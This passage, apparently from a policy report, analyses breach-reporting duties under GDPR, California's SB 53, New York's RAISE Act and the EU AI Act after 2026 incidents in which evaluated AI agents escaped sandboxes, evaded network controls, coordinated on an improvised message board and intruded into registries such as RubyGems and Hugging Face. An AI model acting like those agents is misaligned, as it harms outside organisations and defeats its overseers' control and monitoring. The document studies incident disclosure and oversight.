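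OpenAI had been quicker to report a software flaw. On 6 July, a day after tracing the Artifactory outage to its agents, it told JFrog, the software's developer, about the flaw the agents had used. Security teams have a familiar procedure for reporting flaws to developers, but nothing comparable for telling a stranger about a break-in by the team's own agent.

The contrast is sharper in the case of RubyGems, a public registry of software packages that OpenAI's agents entered in May. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI publicly confirmed its agents' role only in September, when outside researchers were also linking them to the attack (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). OpenAI said the agents had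 sought internet access for "harmless tasks", which may be true, but the registry's staff still had to clean up after the intrusion.

### Who must report, and when

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to its national regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach |
| California's data-breach law | The business that owns the data, to affected residents | Generally 30 days after discovery |
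| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a model with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

None of the three AI laws puts this duty on a contractor such as Irregular, or on a British public body such as AISI.

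#### Data-breach laws

The data-breach laws bind whoever holds the data, not the intruder as such. Leaving out the intruder makes less sense when it is a known company with detailed logs than it did when the typical intruder was a criminal who would ignore any duty to report.

In the hospital example, the laboratory would have to decide whether to notify a regulator and the people in its billing records, but it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the agent. The contractor's call makes the laboratory aware of the intrusion and starts its deadlines, so any delay in calling also delays the warning to patients. A useful call would include which records the agent opened and whether it copied them.

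If an evaluator's logs contain copied patient records and it keeps them to study the agent, it may also take on its own duties under the GDPR, because it is arguably deciding how to use personal data. It would have to protect the copies and report a breach if someone stole them, but it wouldn't clearly be responsible for reporting the original intrusion.

#### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An intrusion by a smaller model falls outside it, however serious. For a model that is large enough, the law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

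- someone gains access to the model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) describes catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths. The law also counts serious injuries towards the 50, and it also covers incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

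The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason OpenAI had no duty to report it: the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

California's SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive it. California could therefore argue that the agents deceived OpenAI when they evaded network controls and coordinated on an improvised message board. But evading a control isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report under SB 53, but the evaluation exclusion is a weak reason for that conclusion.

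Even when California's SB 53 requires a report, the report goes to the state, not the public. The state's public-records law does not cover these reports, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks there is more work to do.

#### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the episode was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been a strong candidate for reporting under that version. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York kept the shorter deadline,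 but developers might not have to report a similar attack in 2027 under either law, for the same reasons.

#### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Credential theft doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, though theft of personal data might count as an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

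Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would have been 25 July.

OpenAI seems to have reported one incident and not another. In early September, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company had filed a report the Act may not have required. For the RubyGems incident, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv treats that as a failure to comply, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A four-day freeze on new accounts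 is a nuisance that would be hard to call serious harm to property. The Code's wording about cyberattacks fits it better.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This wording supports lawyers who think the Act does not cover the 2026 intrusions. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market.

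The Commission replies that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If the exemption covered every test before release, the duty would not apply while developers switch off a model's filters and ask it to hack.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic planned one. A developer that deliberately gave its agents internet access, as AISI did, would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

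The exemption may apply differently to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product, so OpenAI would have to argue that switching off its filters turned it back into a research model, which is hard to accept. Anthropic has the better claim to the exemption because its incidents all happened in routine pre-release tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An obvious example would be an intrusion that involved only an unreleased model.

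#### The Commission's planned investigations

The AI Office has asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry in October. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

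On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the plans who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

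Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first notices, so the companies could argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct. The office could more easily penalise a failure to report that continued after that date, which makes RubyGems a more difficult case for OpenAI than its size suggests.

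### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California obtained information through an investigation that it had not received under SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges more than 80 losses of control, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI made only 27 of them public. If so, more than 50 stayed private. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 as undisclosed, which conflicts with Xinhua's figure.

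The total is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that opened one forbidden web page and a group of agents that took over 41 servers could each count as one loss of control. The Attorney General says OpenAI refused to provide details of the full set, so the state may not know either.

OpenAI was open about Hugging Face in the published reports its spokesperson cited in reply to the suit, but those reports don't explain why the other incidents stayed private. According to Mills, OpenAI announced on the day of the suit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

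Outside evaluators will help the public only if they can choose what to examine and what to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates leave out the RubyGems incident in May, the Australian intrusion in June and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

### The costs of publishing early

The best argument for prompt publication is what happened in July. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and within a week of the disclosure two organisations learned of intrusions they had missed. OpenAI could not have achieved this by writing privately to its own victims, because it did not know that Anthropic's victims existed.

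Speed made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its analysis of the models' behaviour. It had also relied on an AI-led search that missed the records containing the fourth incident. These mistakes are a reason to keep a first notice short. A victim needs to know when the agent got in, what it took and which passwords to replace, but can wait for an explanation of why the model did it.

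Publication can also endanger the victim by showing other attackers where to look. To protect the organisations, Anthropic named none of them and withheld most of its transcripts, though it released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two spent a week removing what the agents had left behind and notifying users the agents had contacted, which was a good use of the time. Anthropic published while it was still trying to reach its third victim, which also seems right as long as nobody could identify the company from the report. Waiting could have let one unresponsive organisation delay the warning to everyone else.

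The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because evaluators' own reports can be used as evidence against them. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and a company with the same record that had disclosed nothing would have looked safer. Staying silent also carries legal risk. Part of California's case is that OpenAI reassured the public about its testing, and each incident it kept private makes those assurances look worse.

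Legislators could reduce the legal risk of reporting an intrusion without excusing the intrusion itself. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA, though the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for evaluators could stop regulators from fining a company based on its own prompt report, while still allowing the victim to sue over the damage.
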